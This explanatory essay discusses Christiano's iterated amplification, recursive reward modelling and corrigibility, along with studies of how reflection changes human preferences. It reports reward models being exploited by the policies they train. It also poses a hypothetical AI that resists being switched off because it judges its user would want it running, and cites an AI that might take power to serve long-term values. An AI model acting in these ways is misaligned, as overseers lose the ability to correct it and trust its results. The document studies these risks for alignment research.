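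The assistants may be copies of one model or separate agents. A more important difference from approval-based amplification is the length of time a reward can cover. Approval-based amplification rewards each answer separately, and in a discussion of William_S's post Christiano described reinforcement learning in his own scheme in similar terms. He explained that the model still writes its answer one word at a time, so it needs the usual algorithms even though it gets a single reward for the whole answer. Recursive reward modelling can reward a long series of actions, so an agent can learn that a dull month of training in January improves its results in June. Hubinger considers this an advantage for capability but a danger for safety. Models with goals about the final outcome might compete to influence it, and it becomes harder to check that a model's goals are limited to its current answer.

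Christiano considers recursive reward modelling an instance of iterated amplification in the broad sense, though he understood that its inventors had developed it mostly independently. The broad sense covers any procedure that alternates between strengthening a judge and training a fast model on the judge's verdicts. The narrower sense suits the doctor's case, because it matters there whether the training preserves her reasoning or only her approval.

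### Training in 2025 and 2026

Current training resembles the distillation half of the scheme much more than the amplification half. Where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding, developers reward models for passing the check and don't need a human judge. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, study what to do in fields where no such check exists, such as moral philosophy, diplomacy and alignment research. They review several methods that use language models as judges. Some judges apply principles or a list of criteria (a *rubric*) written by people or other models, and some reason in writing before they give a score.

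Their own experiments reproduce the problem on a small scale. In one, Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, learned to write short stories, with Claude Opus 4.1 standing in for the human expert. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 learned to plan experiments in alignment research, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. The expert wrote a detailed assessment of each piece of work and scored it out of 100. To save the expert's time, a second copy of the weaker model served as the reward model.

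Training directly on the expert's scores raised them by 39 points for the stories and 18 for the research plans, but took on the order of 100,000 assessments. When the weak reward model did the scoring with no training from the expert, the work improved at first and then got worse within a few hundred steps, although the reward model's scores kept rising. Even when training was stopped at the best point, using the weak reward model achieved only 8% of the possible gain for the stories and 39% for the research plans.

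Ye and Benton tried several ways of teaching the reward model to judge as the expert did.

| Method | Share of the possible gain, stories | Share of the possible gain, research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained reward model | 8% | 39% |
| Reward model with a rubric | up to 35%, with about 50 times fewer assessments | about 35%, with about 30 times fewer |
| Reward model trained on the expert's written assessments | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer; 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

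A reward model that learned only from the expert's scores became exploitable within 200 steps, and this happened again each time the expert corrected it. One that learned only from the expert's written comments did as well as one that learned from both. This is encouraging for distilling deliberation, because it suggests that a judge is harder to fool when it has learned the reasoning behind a verdict as well as the verdict.

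Ye and Benton also derive a rough rule for when training on a substitute judge helps. For a small training step of size η, the change in the expert's average score is approximately

$$\Delta J_{\mathrm{exp}} \approx \eta\, \mathbb{E}\big[R_{\mathrm{exp}}\, A_{\mathrm{pr}}\big]$$

where $R_{\mathrm{exp}}$ is the expert's score for an answer and $A_{\mathrm{pr}}$ is how far the substitute rates that answer above the average for the same question. If the two judges tend to favour the same answers, the expert's score should rise. But training changes which answers the policy gives, and the agreement weakens as it goes on. In some runs the expert's score fell even though the judges still agreed overall. The practical solution was to go back to the expert for fresh assessments, either at fixed intervals or when a small sample of them showed that quality had dropped.

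The results come from two tasks, with one or two runs of each method. The expert was Opus 4.1, not a person, and its scores typically varied by four or five points when it graded the same story repeatedly.

The experiments use very little amplification. The reward model averages several attempts at grading each piece, which takes more computation than a single quick verdict. Rubrics come closest to splitting up a question, because they divide "Is this good?" into separate criteria, but they gave Haiku no advantage over the plain reward model. No human consults copies of the policy to judge its successor, and the expert is a stronger model from outside the loop. Iterated amplification could not rely on such a model, because its judge is supposed to become stronger by consulting the models it has already trained.

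## Which procedure Christiano has in mind

Issa Rice wrote the 2019 comparison of deliberative procedures partly to find out what kind of deliberation Christiano intended for iterated amplification. By the end, Rice understood each procedure better but was no closer to understanding Christiano's overall vision. Christiano had described several procedures, including iterated amplification with reinforcement learning (RL-based IDA) and the human in the counterfactual loop. These seemed very different to Rice, who could not tell which one Christiano considered most plausible.

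Other careful readers had similar trouble. In his 2018 critique, Yudkowsky saw "a lot of free variables" in what Christiano might mean. He thought Christiano's answers to one objection made other difficulties worse, and he could find no single version in which the whole scheme worked. When asked about Christiano's agenda, a developer of recursive reward modelling answered, "I'm not entirely sure."

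The choice matters only if better deliberation leads to a better future. Rice allows that every procedure might lead to a good enough outcome, in which case nobody needs to choose carefully. If some procedures don't, a plan for safe AI could fail because of the deliberation it relies on, even if everything else in it works.

### Four procedures side by side

Rice compares nine procedures, from people thinking for a long time to coherent extrapolated volition, and separates the process of deliberation from its result. Someone can reason in an ordinary way for years and still decline to state her values. Conversely, a distilled reward function is an explicit result of an implicit process. The table below applies Rice's axes to four of Christiano's procedures.

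| | Human in the counterfactual loop | Imitation-based IDA | RL-based IDA | Delegation chain of 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the thinking? | A predictor, and occasionally a real overseer | A person with copies of the model, then a model that imitates them | A policy proposes answers; a person with copies of the model judges them | An AI that predicts a series of future people |
| Do the steps resemble human thought? | Only in the rare real consultations | Each person's work does; the tree as a whole does not | The judging partly does; the search for high scores does not | The predicted people think normally; the AI's predictions need not |
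| Is the result stated or implicit? | Stated, as an instruction | Stated if someone asks about values, otherwise implicit in behaviour | The score is explicit; the reasons are implicit | Mostly implicit in the options the AI keeps open |
| Can a person understand it? | Usually, because a person could have said it | Often the answer, but not all the work behind it | The score, but not the reasons for it | Each choice of successor, but perhaps not the last one's views |
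| What does it require? | Accurate prediction of slow judgements, and competent overseers | Questions that people can split up, and a model able to copy the answers | A well-informed judge, and a reward model that training cannot exploit | Honest answers about possible futures, and people who choose good successors |

The last row and the delegation chain are not in Rice's table. Christiano and his colleagues published the delegation chain two years after Rice's post. Rice lists the counterfactual oracle instead of the counterfactual loop, and has a column for whether the computation happens inside a human brain instead of one for who does the thinking. This table omits Rice's column on whether people combine intermediate results themselves.

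Two of the judgements also differ. Rice classes both versions of iterated amplification as unlike human thought and their output as beyond human understanding. Both descriptions fit the whole tree of 11,111 people, but not every part of it. When the doctor splits up the question of which job she wants, she reasons as people normally do, and she can understand the answer "The institute, unless the clinic is about to reopen."

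Unlike the loop and both versions of iterated amplification, the delegation chain lets the AI act before the procedure has produced a judgement. For example, the landowner's AI can sign the short lease without knowing what anyone will eventually conclude about fish.

### What "short-term preferences-on-reflection" means

Christiano came closest to explaining what he meant in a September 2019 discussion with Dai, Rice and others, which began under his post *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The post deals with competition between people and an AI that has goals of its own. Such an AI could gather money and power while people were still working out what they wanted. The assumption is that people with equally capable AI help could adapt whatever strategy the competing AI used and so gain *flexible influence*, meaning resources and control they could later use for any purpose.

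Dai saw a conflict between this aim and an AI that respects its user's short-term preferences. People make many mistakes that an ideal strategist would avoid, and an AI that respects those mistakes will lose ground to one without such a user. Christiano replied that he meant preferences like wanting to make money while staying in control of it, or, better still, wanting flexible influence. He did not mean preferences like wanting to start a car company because it sounds profitable.

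But his earlier posts gave much narrower examples, such as an AI that learns that its user wants to schedule an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. Dai suspected that the vague term let Christiano argue from narrow preferences that the AI would be safe and from broad ones that it could compete. Christiano answered that the narrow examples were candidates for the distillation step, where a model doesn't have to surpass its overseer. The AI that people use, he said, would learn from a smarter AI, which would know as much about the value of resources as any rival.

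He then wrote that corrigibility is about "short-term preferences-on-reflection". The doctor may not be able to tell whether she is in control of her AI, so her preference to be in control has to mean control as she would judge it on reflection.

In response, Rice listed six things that "short" and "long" might mean, guessed which Christiano intended in each case, and asked him to correct the guesses.

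| Sense | "Short" | "Long" | Rice's guess | Christiano's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Time | Preferences about the near future | Preferences about the distant future | Short, except when the AI must gather resources | Short |
| 2. What guides the AI | An estimate of how good the next action is | An open-ended goal for the future | Short | Short |
| 3. Reflection | What the person thinks now | What she would think after much more reflection | Long, with the AI predicting the result | Long, which is what "on reflection" adds |
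| 4. Search | The AI misses interesting consequences | The AI finds them | Long | A separate matter, about how capable the AI is |
| 5. Aim | "Whatever she wants" | The particular thing she wants | Short | A separate matter |
| 6. Understanding | She can follow the reasons herself | She can evaluate them with help from AI | Long | Neither |

Another commenter worried that the first sense could lead an AI to conclude that its user wants to live on sweets. On reflection, people do like the taste of sweets and avoid them only because of later consequences, which an AI that cared only about the near future would ignore. Christiano explained that he meant preferences about what happens soon, which depend partly on its later effects. The doctor's wish not to be on call tonight is short-term in this sense, even if her reason is a worry about her health in ten years.

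Christiano's use of terms also shifted between posts, which is a reason not to rely heavily on a single phrase from any one of them. He said in this exchange that he did not use "narrow" and "short-term" interchangeably, but conceded that he had done so in an older post that Dai pointed to.

### A mechanism, not a definition

Christiano's answer to the sixth item bears on iterated amplification, which gives a person AI help and treats her judgement as a guide to what she would conclude on reflection. He called this a hypothesis. He thought the judgement of "humans with AI help" might be a reasonable way to capture preferences-on-reflection, but that it doesn't define them.

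Rice also objected that people change their minds when they reflect, so an AI that follows the doctor's reflective judgement may do things that make the present doctor unhappy. Christiano replied that "actual preferences" might be a better term for what he had in mind. Their important property is that he would rather have an AI that satisfied them than any other kind. Any particular idealised process of reflection could fail to capture them, for example by making him selfish and opposed to his present values, and perhaps every such process would fail.

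He still thinks idealised reflection is the best mechanism people can hope to find, because it can make use of any other. For instance, if solving meta-ethics is a better way to find the doctor's values, a good process of reflection will lead her to study meta-ethics.

This argument supports reflection in general but gives no reason to prefer one procedure to another. It also assumes that the person reflecting will recognise the better method and adopt it. A tree of people who each work for an hour might never discover that the question needs a year of one person's life, and an overseer who has only a day might not either.

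### Dai's reconstruction

Dai tried to put Christiano's position into a single description. Applied to the doctor's AI, it has four steps.

1. The AI learns from her how she thinks people should deliberate. Perhaps she wants to sleep on large decisions and hear from someone who disagrees with her.
2. It works out what method of evaluating actions she would arrive at if she deliberated in that way.
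3. It looks for an action that it can explain well enough for a hypothetical person, using that method and perhaps other AI assistants, to judge it good.
4. It takes that action.

Deliberation is used twice here, first to choose a method of evaluation and then to apply it. The distinction between understanding and evaluating, which Rice credited to Dai, matters in the third step, where the hypothetical person only has to follow a procedure that returns a verdict. She may never understand the whole case for the action. Dai therefore proposed treating how well she understands it and how much AI help she gets as separate questions.

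Dai remained unsure who this person was. She could be the doctor, judging by what she wants, an overseer, judging what the doctor would want, or a metaphor for a process spread over many people and machines. Christiano answered Dai's other questions in the exchange but apparently not this one. The answer matters because, if she is an overseer, someone who has never met the doctor decides how much the doctor's evenings matter.

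### Corrigibility and the off switch

Dai also noticed that Christiano's idea of corrigibility differed from MIRI's original one. MIRI defined a corrigible system as one that cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it, even though rational agents usually have reasons to resist. Such a system tolerates being switched off, does not deceive its programmers, repairs or reports broken safety measures, and ensures that any new system it builds also has these properties.

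Suppose the doctor tries to switch off her AI, but the AI believes that on reflection she would want it to keep running. If it serves her preferences-on-reflection, it may resist. It would then not meet MIRI's definition, even if its belief were correct.

Christiano replied that "corrigible" and "satisfying short-term preferences-on-reflection" are not synonyms. He expected an AI that satisfies those preferences to be corrigible in most cases, because people who reflect usually want an AI they can correct. They might sometimes prefer one they can't correct, but he thought it could be wise to enforce corrigibility even then, to protect against error.

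Christiano had argued that corrigibility is relatively easy to learn. Dai answered that the AI must also learn how its user wants to reflect, and must start from an accurate picture of the right person. Otherwise it could correctly learn that its user wants a working off switch today, reflect badly on her behalf, and conclude that she doesn't really want one. Christiano agreed that the AI still has to be trying to do the right thing, which nobody has clearly defined, and he thought this was the most likely point of failure. So even an AI that only helps with the next few actions depends on some account of good reflection.

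### Reward training as the intended method

Rice's question has at least four possible answers. Christiano may intend reward training, imitation, or different procedures for different parts of a system. Or he may think that an AI needs only a little deliberation about its next actions, while the people it protects settle their values later.

There is good evidence that Christiano has reward training in mind. In the comments on William_S's 2019 post about the two versions, he wrote that he usually names reinforcement learning as the intended method of distillation. The only possible exception he mentioned was a post that compares the scheme to AlphaGo Zero. The central post in his series *Iterated Amplification*, "Benign model-free RL", presents the scheme as an outline into which researchers can insert any suitable algorithm, including one for learning a reward.

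He was more explicit in his comments on a summary of his agenda that someone else drafted in 2019 and published in 2020. Maximising the overseer's approval, he wrote, "is my preferred approach to distillation". He added that the overseer would be a team of humans and AI, because a person alone would not understand the AI's actions at all. Using approval alone might hold the AI back, but an amplified overseer can take long-term consequences into account.

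Christiano described a similar arrangement on 11 December 2022, in a discussion with Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI safety company. A planning system proposes actions, and a human scores a random sample of them with help from a supervising system. Both systems are parts of one model and learn from the same data. The human rewards the planning system for good plans and the supervising system for accurate answers.

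Alfour suspected that the planner might learn to think years ahead while the supervisor could judge only the next day. Christiano asked what would improve the planner but not the supervisor, since they share everything they learn. He was working on a different failure, in which the planner implicitly knows something about a plan's consequences but the supervisor doesn't use that knowledge in its answers. Eliciting such knowledge was also the main problem of his 2021 report.

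In 2022, Christiano usually imagined the human scoring an action before seeing its results, which fits the "short" end of Rice's second sense. But he had chosen the simplest plan that would serve the discussion, and he said his favourite plan might be more complicated. His 2022 description is therefore weaker evidence than his 2019 comments.

All of this concerns how the model learns more than how the overseer deliberates, since she can split up her question in much the same way whether she writes an answer or scores one.

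### The case for imitation

In the 2018 experiments on Christiano's scheme, the model learned to reproduce the amplified expert's answers, so anyone who knew the scheme from that work would have thought of imitation. William_S usually thought of that version too. The recursive reward modelling paper described amplification as "imitating expert reasoning", a label chosen after consultation with Christiano. Christiano also called HCH, the ideal tree of humans, the best precise definition of a person's enlightened judgement. That description suits imitation better, since a perfect imitator would reproduce that judgement.

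By late 2019, however, he seems to have moved away from it. In a comment on Hubinger's overview, Dai recalled from emails that September that Christiano and Ought had decided to replace imitation with approval. Christiano's main reason was that an amplified overseer may become too capable for the model to copy. Trying to match the overseer as closely as possible could then produce bad results, unless researchers found a sophisticated way to define "close".

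William Saunders, who took part in the same emails, preferred imitation where it was possible. He thought approval was easier to test with people, because imitation can need a very large tree to complete a task, and because experts who know the whole tree can help with the evaluation. He also thought approval could be safe, but admitted that he had not yet given Dai a full argument for this.

Christiano's own use of the terms makes the contrast less sharp. He regards reinforcement learning as one possible way to imitate someone, and he expected to start from a model trained to predict text in any case. He told the 2019 summary's writer that the field might plausibly develop through imitation, and that he wanted a safe method that could compete with it. In the strategy-stealing discussion, he said that the AI people use would come from imitating a smarter AI, learning its values or maximising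 its approval, without choosing between them. He preferred approval in 2019, but his overall approach doesn't seem to depend on it.

### Different procedures for different jobs

In response to Rice's post, Dai said that Christiano might himself be uncertain, or might not yet have explained what he thought. Dai also suggested that different levels of a system could use different forms of deliberation, for example one for the overseer and another for the end user.

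The doctor's AI could combine these procedures, since each does a different job. During training, the company that makes it uses an amplified overseer to score its answers. When the doctor uses it, it predicts what she would say after a week's thought and occasionally asks her, as in the counterfactual loop. For decisions that affect the next ten years, it keeps her options open and leaves the conclusion to people she would trust.

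This fits several things Christiano wrote. He told Dai that narrow methods belong to the distillation step and that the AI that people use has a broader task. The 2021 report also separates training an AI to answer narrow questions honestly from using those answers to define a goal. Amplification could in principle help with the training, and the delegation chain could then supply the goal.

But Christiano doesn't seem to have assigned his procedures to levels in this way. He wrote about them between 2012 and 2021, and some of the differences may only reflect changes of mind. Dai's suggestion is a sensible account of a system that someone could build, but it is mostly inference about what Christiano had in mind.

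One of his comments does support separating training from the user's own deliberation. He wrote that the human "isn't really an essential part" of iterated amplification, and thought it reasonably likely that developers would start from a simple core of corrigible reasoning instead of a person. Training would then no longer extend anyone's deliberation, and human judgement would enter later, through the system's users.

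### A little deliberation now and more later

Rice noticed that Christiano seemed to expect an AI to learn human values in two rounds. In a passage Rice quotes, Christiano says that an excellent agent with only a minimal understanding of human values "seems OK". Such an agent could keep up with its competitors and stay under human control. After learning more from people, it could help them achieve what they value.

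In the first round, the AI needs to judge whether people are safe, informed and in control. Most questions about how to live can wait for the second round. The idea appears in Christiano's writing from 2016, when he remarked on how much a day with someone can reveal, to 2021, when he described the delegation chain. When Alfour worried in 2022 about how later systems might change, Christiano replied that the main task for now was to build aligned machine-learning systems, which would be better placed to deal with their successors.

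A remark Christiano made in April 2018 shows how this differs from his original version of indirect normativity. He imagined an AI that effectively pursued an indirect definition of his long-term values, and that would probably take power from him in the short term to expand faster or keep him safe. He called such an AI "aligned" but not "corrigible". Iterated amplification was meant to produce corrigible systems, which leave the user in control even when taking over might serve her long-term values better.

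The delegation chain of 2021 is harder to classify. It gives people time to settle their values, as a corrigible AI would. But the AI picks whichever action the final delegate likes best, so it has a long-term goal in Rice's second sense. Christiano and his colleagues hoped that this goal would itself lead the AI to keep people safe and in charge of their own thinking. The texts don't show that he had given up the earlier, more limited aim.

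Waiting is safe only if people can compete while they wait. One commenter on *The strategy-stealing assumption* praised its list of ways the assumption could fail, but thought Christiano should have concluded that it was "more-or-less totally false". The commenter argued that people would have handicaps that a rival with a single goal would not: they and their AI systems would quarrel, obey laws and customs, and lack a clear idea of what they wanted, and safety measures might make their systems less capable.

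Even a perfectly aligned AI could lose influence for its users if they cared little about the distant future. Suppose people control 99% of the world's resources and set aside a tenth of them for long-term use, while an unaligned AI controls 1% and sets aside everything. Its share of the long-term resources is then

$$\frac{1}{0.1 \times 99 + 1} \approx 9.2\%$$

These figures are invented. Christiano accepted that an unaligned AI might gain such an advantage, but argued that it would happen only once and wouldn't change the basic competition. If everyone's savings then grow at the same rate, the AI's share stays at 9.2%. Dai objected that people might decide on reflection that they should have saved much more, and would then regret a permanent loss. Christiano shared the worry that people could misuse the new opportunities AI gives them, for instance by handing their resources to an unaligned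 system because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

Decisions like these can't wait for the second round. A doctor who takes the wrong job can usually leave it, but a society that gives control to the wrong system may not be able to take it back. The AI would have to recognise such decisions early and have enough information about what its users would judge on reflection to advise them well.

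### What the texts settle

Christiano's preference for reward training is compatible with his hope that people will settle their values later, and he probably held both. Reward training is a way to produce the AI, and the two-round plan explains why the AI could be good enough before anyone has finished deliberating. On this reading, iterated amplification relies on an AI-assisted overseer to judge whether proposed actions are good, including whether they leave people in control. The longer deliberation about what people actually prefer happens mostly outside training, among the people the AI protects.

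That answers part of Rice's question. It also makes the quality of ordinary human deliberation matter more than the phrase "idealised reflection" suggests, because people would finish the work while living real lives, with whatever help and pressures come from their AI systems.

It is unclear from the texts whose reflection counts when the overseer and the user disagree, or how much reflection is enough to judge that someone is in control. In the 2022 discussion, Christiano still described a bad action as one the AI knows people wouldn't like on reflection, without saying how they would reflect. He does not appear to have specified a procedure publicly since then.

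## What individuals conclude when they think longer

Each of Christiano's procedures relies on people finding out what they want by thinking, for an hour or over several years. Psychologists and economists have long disagreed about whether people usually have existing preferences to discover. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic argued that when people are asked for a preference, they often construct one from whatever the question brings to mind. The economist Charles Plott proposed that people have consistent underlying preferences and discover them through practice, so their early choices are impulsive and later ones come closer to what they want.

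A person's choices may become more consistent as she thinks, whether she is discovering a preference or constructing one, so greater consistency is weak evidence of discovery. If the doctor already prefers the institute to the hospital, thinking the question through carefully a second time should lead her back to the institute, but if she constructs the preference as she goes, she could reach a different answer that is just as free of contradictions. Reaching the same answer twice, or reaching it whatever order the considerations came up in, would be stronger evidence that she already had the preference.

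### A preference that survives the arguments

Cailloux and Meinard (2018), in *A formal framework for deliberated judgment*, propose that anyone who advises a person on a decision should rely on her *deliberated judgment*, which takes account of arguments and counter-arguments. The philosopher John Rawls inspired the idea. Cailloux (2023), in *Falsifiability of theories of deliberated preferences*, gives an exact version for a choice between two options. It starts from what a person would choose after hearing any series of arguments, in any order. An argument *a* is *decisive* for her in favour of option *p* if

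$$\text{she chooses } p \text{ after every series } (a_1, \dots, a_n) \text{ in which } a \text{ is one of the last two}$$

A person's *deliberated preference* is *p* if at least one argument is decisive for *p*. An argument *a* is decisive if she prefers *p* whenever *a* is the last or second-to-last argument she has heard, so no single counter-argument can change her mind. Two further arguments might, but hearing *a* again would bring her back to *p*.

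Some people have no deliberated preference. Suppose the doctor hears that the institute would free her evenings, then that she would have to give up her patients, and decides to stay at the hospital. If she had heard the same points in the opposite order, she would have left. Neither point is decisive, because she hears both in each case but chooses differently. Unless some third argument settles the matter, her conclusion depends on when she stops thinking.

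Deliberated preferences, defined this way, are also hard to check because the doctor can't unhear an argument. Anyone who sees how she reacts to the argument about evenings first will never see how she would have reacted to the one about patients first. Cailloux shows that, with two or more arguments, no amount of observation can verify a theory that infers people's deliberated preferences from some of their reactions. A system that predicts what the doctor would conclude relies on such a theory. Observation can refute some theories about how people react to arguments, but Cailloux was still investigating when a theory can be both refutable and informative about a particular person. Someone must also decide which arguments to include, and Cailloux treats that as a value judgment that no experiment can settle.

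### Rules that people want to follow

Most experiments on second thoughts use gambles, because economists have exact rules for consistent choices between them. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) studied six of these rules with 110 people, most of them students at Ohio State University. One rule, transitivity, requires that someone who chooses A over B and B over C also choose A over C. Another, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires that someone who picks tea when offered tea, coffee and juice also pick tea when there is no juice.

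The sessions lasted about an hour and had three parts.

1. For each rule, participants decided whether to let it make a choice for them or to choose for themselves. Among the rules were their opposites, such as one that picks C over A for someone who prefers A to B and B to C.
2. They made 33 choices between gambles, any of which might determine their pay. Nielsen and Rehbeck had picked gambles that often lead people to break the rules.
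3. They saw each conflict between a rule they had selected and the gambles they had chosen. They could change the gambles, drop the rule, do both or do nothing.

About 85% of participants wanted a given rule to choose for them, while only about 10% wanted its opposite. But those who had selected a rule were no better at following it. They broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had not selected it, a difference that could be due to chance. When participants saw that their gambles broke a rule they had selected, they changed the gambles to fit the rule in 47% of cases and gave up the rule in 13%. In another 37%, they kept both.

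Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret the 47% as mistakes by the participants' own standards. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed the data in *Reconsidering mistakes* and found support for this interpretation in only two of the six rules, transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives. For the other four, they found no reliable sign that people corrected violations of the rule more readily than violations of its opposite. They then repeated the experiment online with 451 Americans, testing only the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

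| | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Selected the rule | 83% | 78% |
| Selected its opposite | 12% | 51% |
| Share of violations corrected, rule | 71% | 21% |
| Share of violations corrected, opposite | 17% | 7% |

The difference between the rule and its opposite also appeared in a larger sample, which took an online version lasting about 15 minutes, but these participants made far fewer corrections. At least 29% of them must have selected both the rule and its opposite, which suggests that many weren't thinking hard.

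One of the four rules without a reliable effect is independence, which requires that if someone prefers one gamble to another, mixing the same third gamble into both should not reverse that preference. According to Bayle and colleagues, Slovic and Amos Tversky found in 1974 that people kept breaking this rule after reading arguments for it. Humphrey and Kruse replicated the result fifty years later. Bayle and colleagues offer two explanations. People may understand the rule and reject it, in which case they have reached a considered view that differs from the economists'. Or the rule may be too complicated for them to recognise when they have broken it, in which case they have not yet considered the question.

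These experiments test stability, and only within one session. They also give people more help than they would have when thinking alone. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) observes that the two main experimental approaches both involve some "education" or "preaching". The experimenters find the contradiction and show it to the participant, who would otherwise have to notice it herself.

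### The same questions, a few weeks later

Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, came closer to separating the two views because they had many of their participants think the questions through twice. Their reasoning resembles Christiano's in that they assume reconsidered choices are closer to what people would want if they deliberated fully and made no errors of reasoning.

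In their experiment, 596 students at Cornell University made 37 imaginary choices about investing for retirement. The same choice came up in several forms. For example, a student might see an investment as two successive events, each with a 50% chance, and later as a single event with the combined chances worked out. If she chose differently, the computer showed her both answers and asked whether that made sense. She could keep both, change either one or swap them. The computer also asked about some pairs of answers that already agreed, to measure how often people change an answer merely because they are asked about it. Two to four weeks later, 237 of the students came back and repeated the process. The survey took about an hour each time, including the instructions.

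For those 237 students, Benjamin and colleagues report how often they broke each rule, as a share of the times they could have.

| | First answers | End of second session |
|---|---|---|
| Different answers to the same choice, all six rules | 22.4% | 8.4% |
| Different answers to two-stage and one-stage versions | 26.1% | 8.9% |
| Different answers after turning down a safe investment | 13.9% | 14.2% |
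| Circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A) | 38.1% | 5.3% |

The students reconciled inconsistent answers in 46.0% of the cases where they could, but changed only 1.9% of the pairs that already agreed, so the question alone was not enough to make them change. The six rules break the independence rule into simpler parts, and the students came to follow five of them much more closely. This makes it more likely that complexity explains at least some of the resistance to the independence rule in the other experiments.

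The exception is the rule that an investor's later choices should not depend on whether she has already turned down a safe option. Students broke it as often at the end as at the beginning. Benjamin and colleagues think some students may really care about what they gave up. The researchers tested one explanation, that giving up a sure payment makes people more willing to take risks, but about as many students became more cautious as became bolder.

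Students made the same choice in both sessions 68.1% of the time before reconsidering and 72.2% of the time after. Most of them faced different sums of money in the second session, so some changes may have been sensible. Among those who faced the same sums, the figure rose from 72.5% to 77.7%.

Benjamin and colleagues conclude that students were moving toward the same preferences in both sessions. The figures support this, but the movement was small. Reconsidering removed nearly two-thirds of the inconsistencies, but only about a fifth of the mismatches between sessions among students who saw the same sums. Some students may have had no preference between the options. Others seem to have resolved the same contradiction differently in the two sessions, a few weeks apart, as one would expect if they were constructing their preferences.

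The students' explanations are just as mixed. They said 45.7% of the changes corrected a mistake they had made the first time, and for another 38.4% they chose "Answering all of these questions made me change what I want." Benjamin and colleagues count both answers as acceptance of the rule the student had broken. They think the second suggests that deliberation had helped students understand their preferences better. Taken literally, however, the second describes a new preference, and Lichtenstein and Slovic could cite it to support their view.

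These figures also matter for the human in the counterfactual loop, where a system must predict what an overseer would conclude. Its accuracy is limited by how reliably she reaches the same conclusion. Suppose that on every question a student picks her more usual option with probability *q*, independently in each session. Her two answers then match with probability

$$m = q^2 + (1-q)^2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \sqrt{2m - 1}\right)$$

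For *m* = 0.777, *q* is about 0.87. Even a system that had her usual answer to every question would be wrong about 13% of the time, unless it also had information about what would sway her that day. If her answers are less consistent on some questions than on others, the error rate is higher.

Each person in the earlier example of a tree of 11,111 people also worked for an hour, so these experiments are a reasonable test of a single position in that tree. But the students' questions were much easier than the doctor's. She would have to decide which considerations matter, while the students only had to compare sums of money and probabilities they were given.

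### When reasons get in the way

Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that people who deliberate under conditions somewhat closer to ideal won't necessarily make choices closer to those they would make under ideal conditions. They saw no sign of this problem within their sessions, but the psychologist Timothy Wilson and his colleagues did in small experiments in the early 1990s. Students who analysed why they liked or disliked several jams agreed less with experts' ratings than students who simply rated the jams. In another experiment, students who analysed their reasons before choosing a poster to take home were less satisfied with their choice a few weeks later than students who hadn't.

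The jam experiment tests correctness only if experts' ratings are the right standard for other people's preferences. The poster experiment is more relevant to actual preferences, because the students later judged their own choices. Wilson's explanation was that people give the reasons that are easiest to put into words, then adjust their preferences to match. This is a particular worry for iterated amplification, because the doctor must put her question into words before she can split it up. She may give salary and evenings too much weight because they are easy to write down. However, the students thought for only minutes, and longer reflection might have corrected the effect.

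Training in philosophy doesn't seem to solve the problem either. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman found that the order in which professional philosophers read moral dilemmas affected their judgements, even when they were asked to reflect. This is a failure of agreement, since people who started from different cases reached different verdicts. The result also resembles Cailloux's example, although the philosophers were responding to a series of cases rather than arguments.

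Matthew Stanley and his colleagues found that people who had decided what to do in a moral dilemma rarely changed their decision after considering reasons for and against it. This stability is poor evidence for deliberation if the reasons had little to do with it. Christiano's procedures need people who are swayed by the reasons and not by the order of the cases. People in all these studies had far less time than the doctor's week, and none of the studies shows what would happen if someone returned to the same dilemma every day for a month.

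### Changing what people buy

Ethics teaching offers a test outside the laboratory, over a longer period. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) divided 1,332 philosophy students at the University of California, Riverside, into two groups. One group read a ten-page article against eating meat, could watch an eleven-minute film, and discussed the arguments for 50 minutes. The other group did the same with charitable giving. Beforehand, Cokelet and Singer expected students to buy less meat after the class on meat, while Schwitzgebel expected no detectable difference.

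The receipts of 495 students showed that Schwitzgebel was wrong. Before the class, 52% of purchases of at least $4.99 contained meat, both among students who would study the ethics of eating meat and among those who wouldn't. Afterwards the share fell to 45% in the first group and stayed at 52% in the second. In the first group, 43% agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% in the second.

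This teaching involved discussion with other people, so the students weren't only thinking alone. The assigned reading also argued only one side, though the instructors covered objections in class, and all the instructors who taught the topic were vegetarians. *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023) reports a study in which the instructors had a variety of diets and only half the students saw a film. The share of students who called factory-farmed meat unethical rose from 37% to 54%, whether or not they saw the film. Among 113 students whose receipts were available, the share of larger purchases containing meat fell from 51% to 42%, while a comparison group showed no change. The effect on purchases may have been larger for students who saw the film.

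The researchers chose meat partly because most philosophers who write about it agree that the typical North American should eat less factory-farmed meat. If those philosophers are right, the experiments are a rare test of whether people reach the correct answer to a question about values, and the students moved toward it. But the results don't show whether the students discovered what they already cared about or adopted a new value from a persuasive article, because their receipts would look the same either way. The 2021 delegation chain averages over many possible influences to protect people from manipulation. Doing that here would require someone to decide whether the article was a good argument or just an effective advertisement.

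It is also unclear how long the change lasts. Schwitzgebel and colleagues estimate that the effect in their first experiment lasted at least several weeks. They also describe an experiment in which Jalil and others taught economics students for about 55 minutes about the effects of meat on the climate and on health. The share of the students' meals that contained meat fell from about 58% to 54%, then slowly returned to roughly its earlier level by the end of the academic year. A single step in the landowner's chain of delegates lasts a year. Schwitzgebel and colleagues had hoped to look for effects that lasted at least that long, but the pandemic prevented them from collecting the data.

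Professional ethicists provide some indirect evidence about much longer reflection. Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust found that ethicists behaved no better than other professors across many measures, including giving to charity, answering students' emails and keeping in touch with their mothers. Philosophy professors were much more likely than other professors to say that eating meat is morally bad, but they reported eating it about as often. These comparisons can't show how years of philosophy affected anyone, because people who become philosophers may differ from other professors to begin with.

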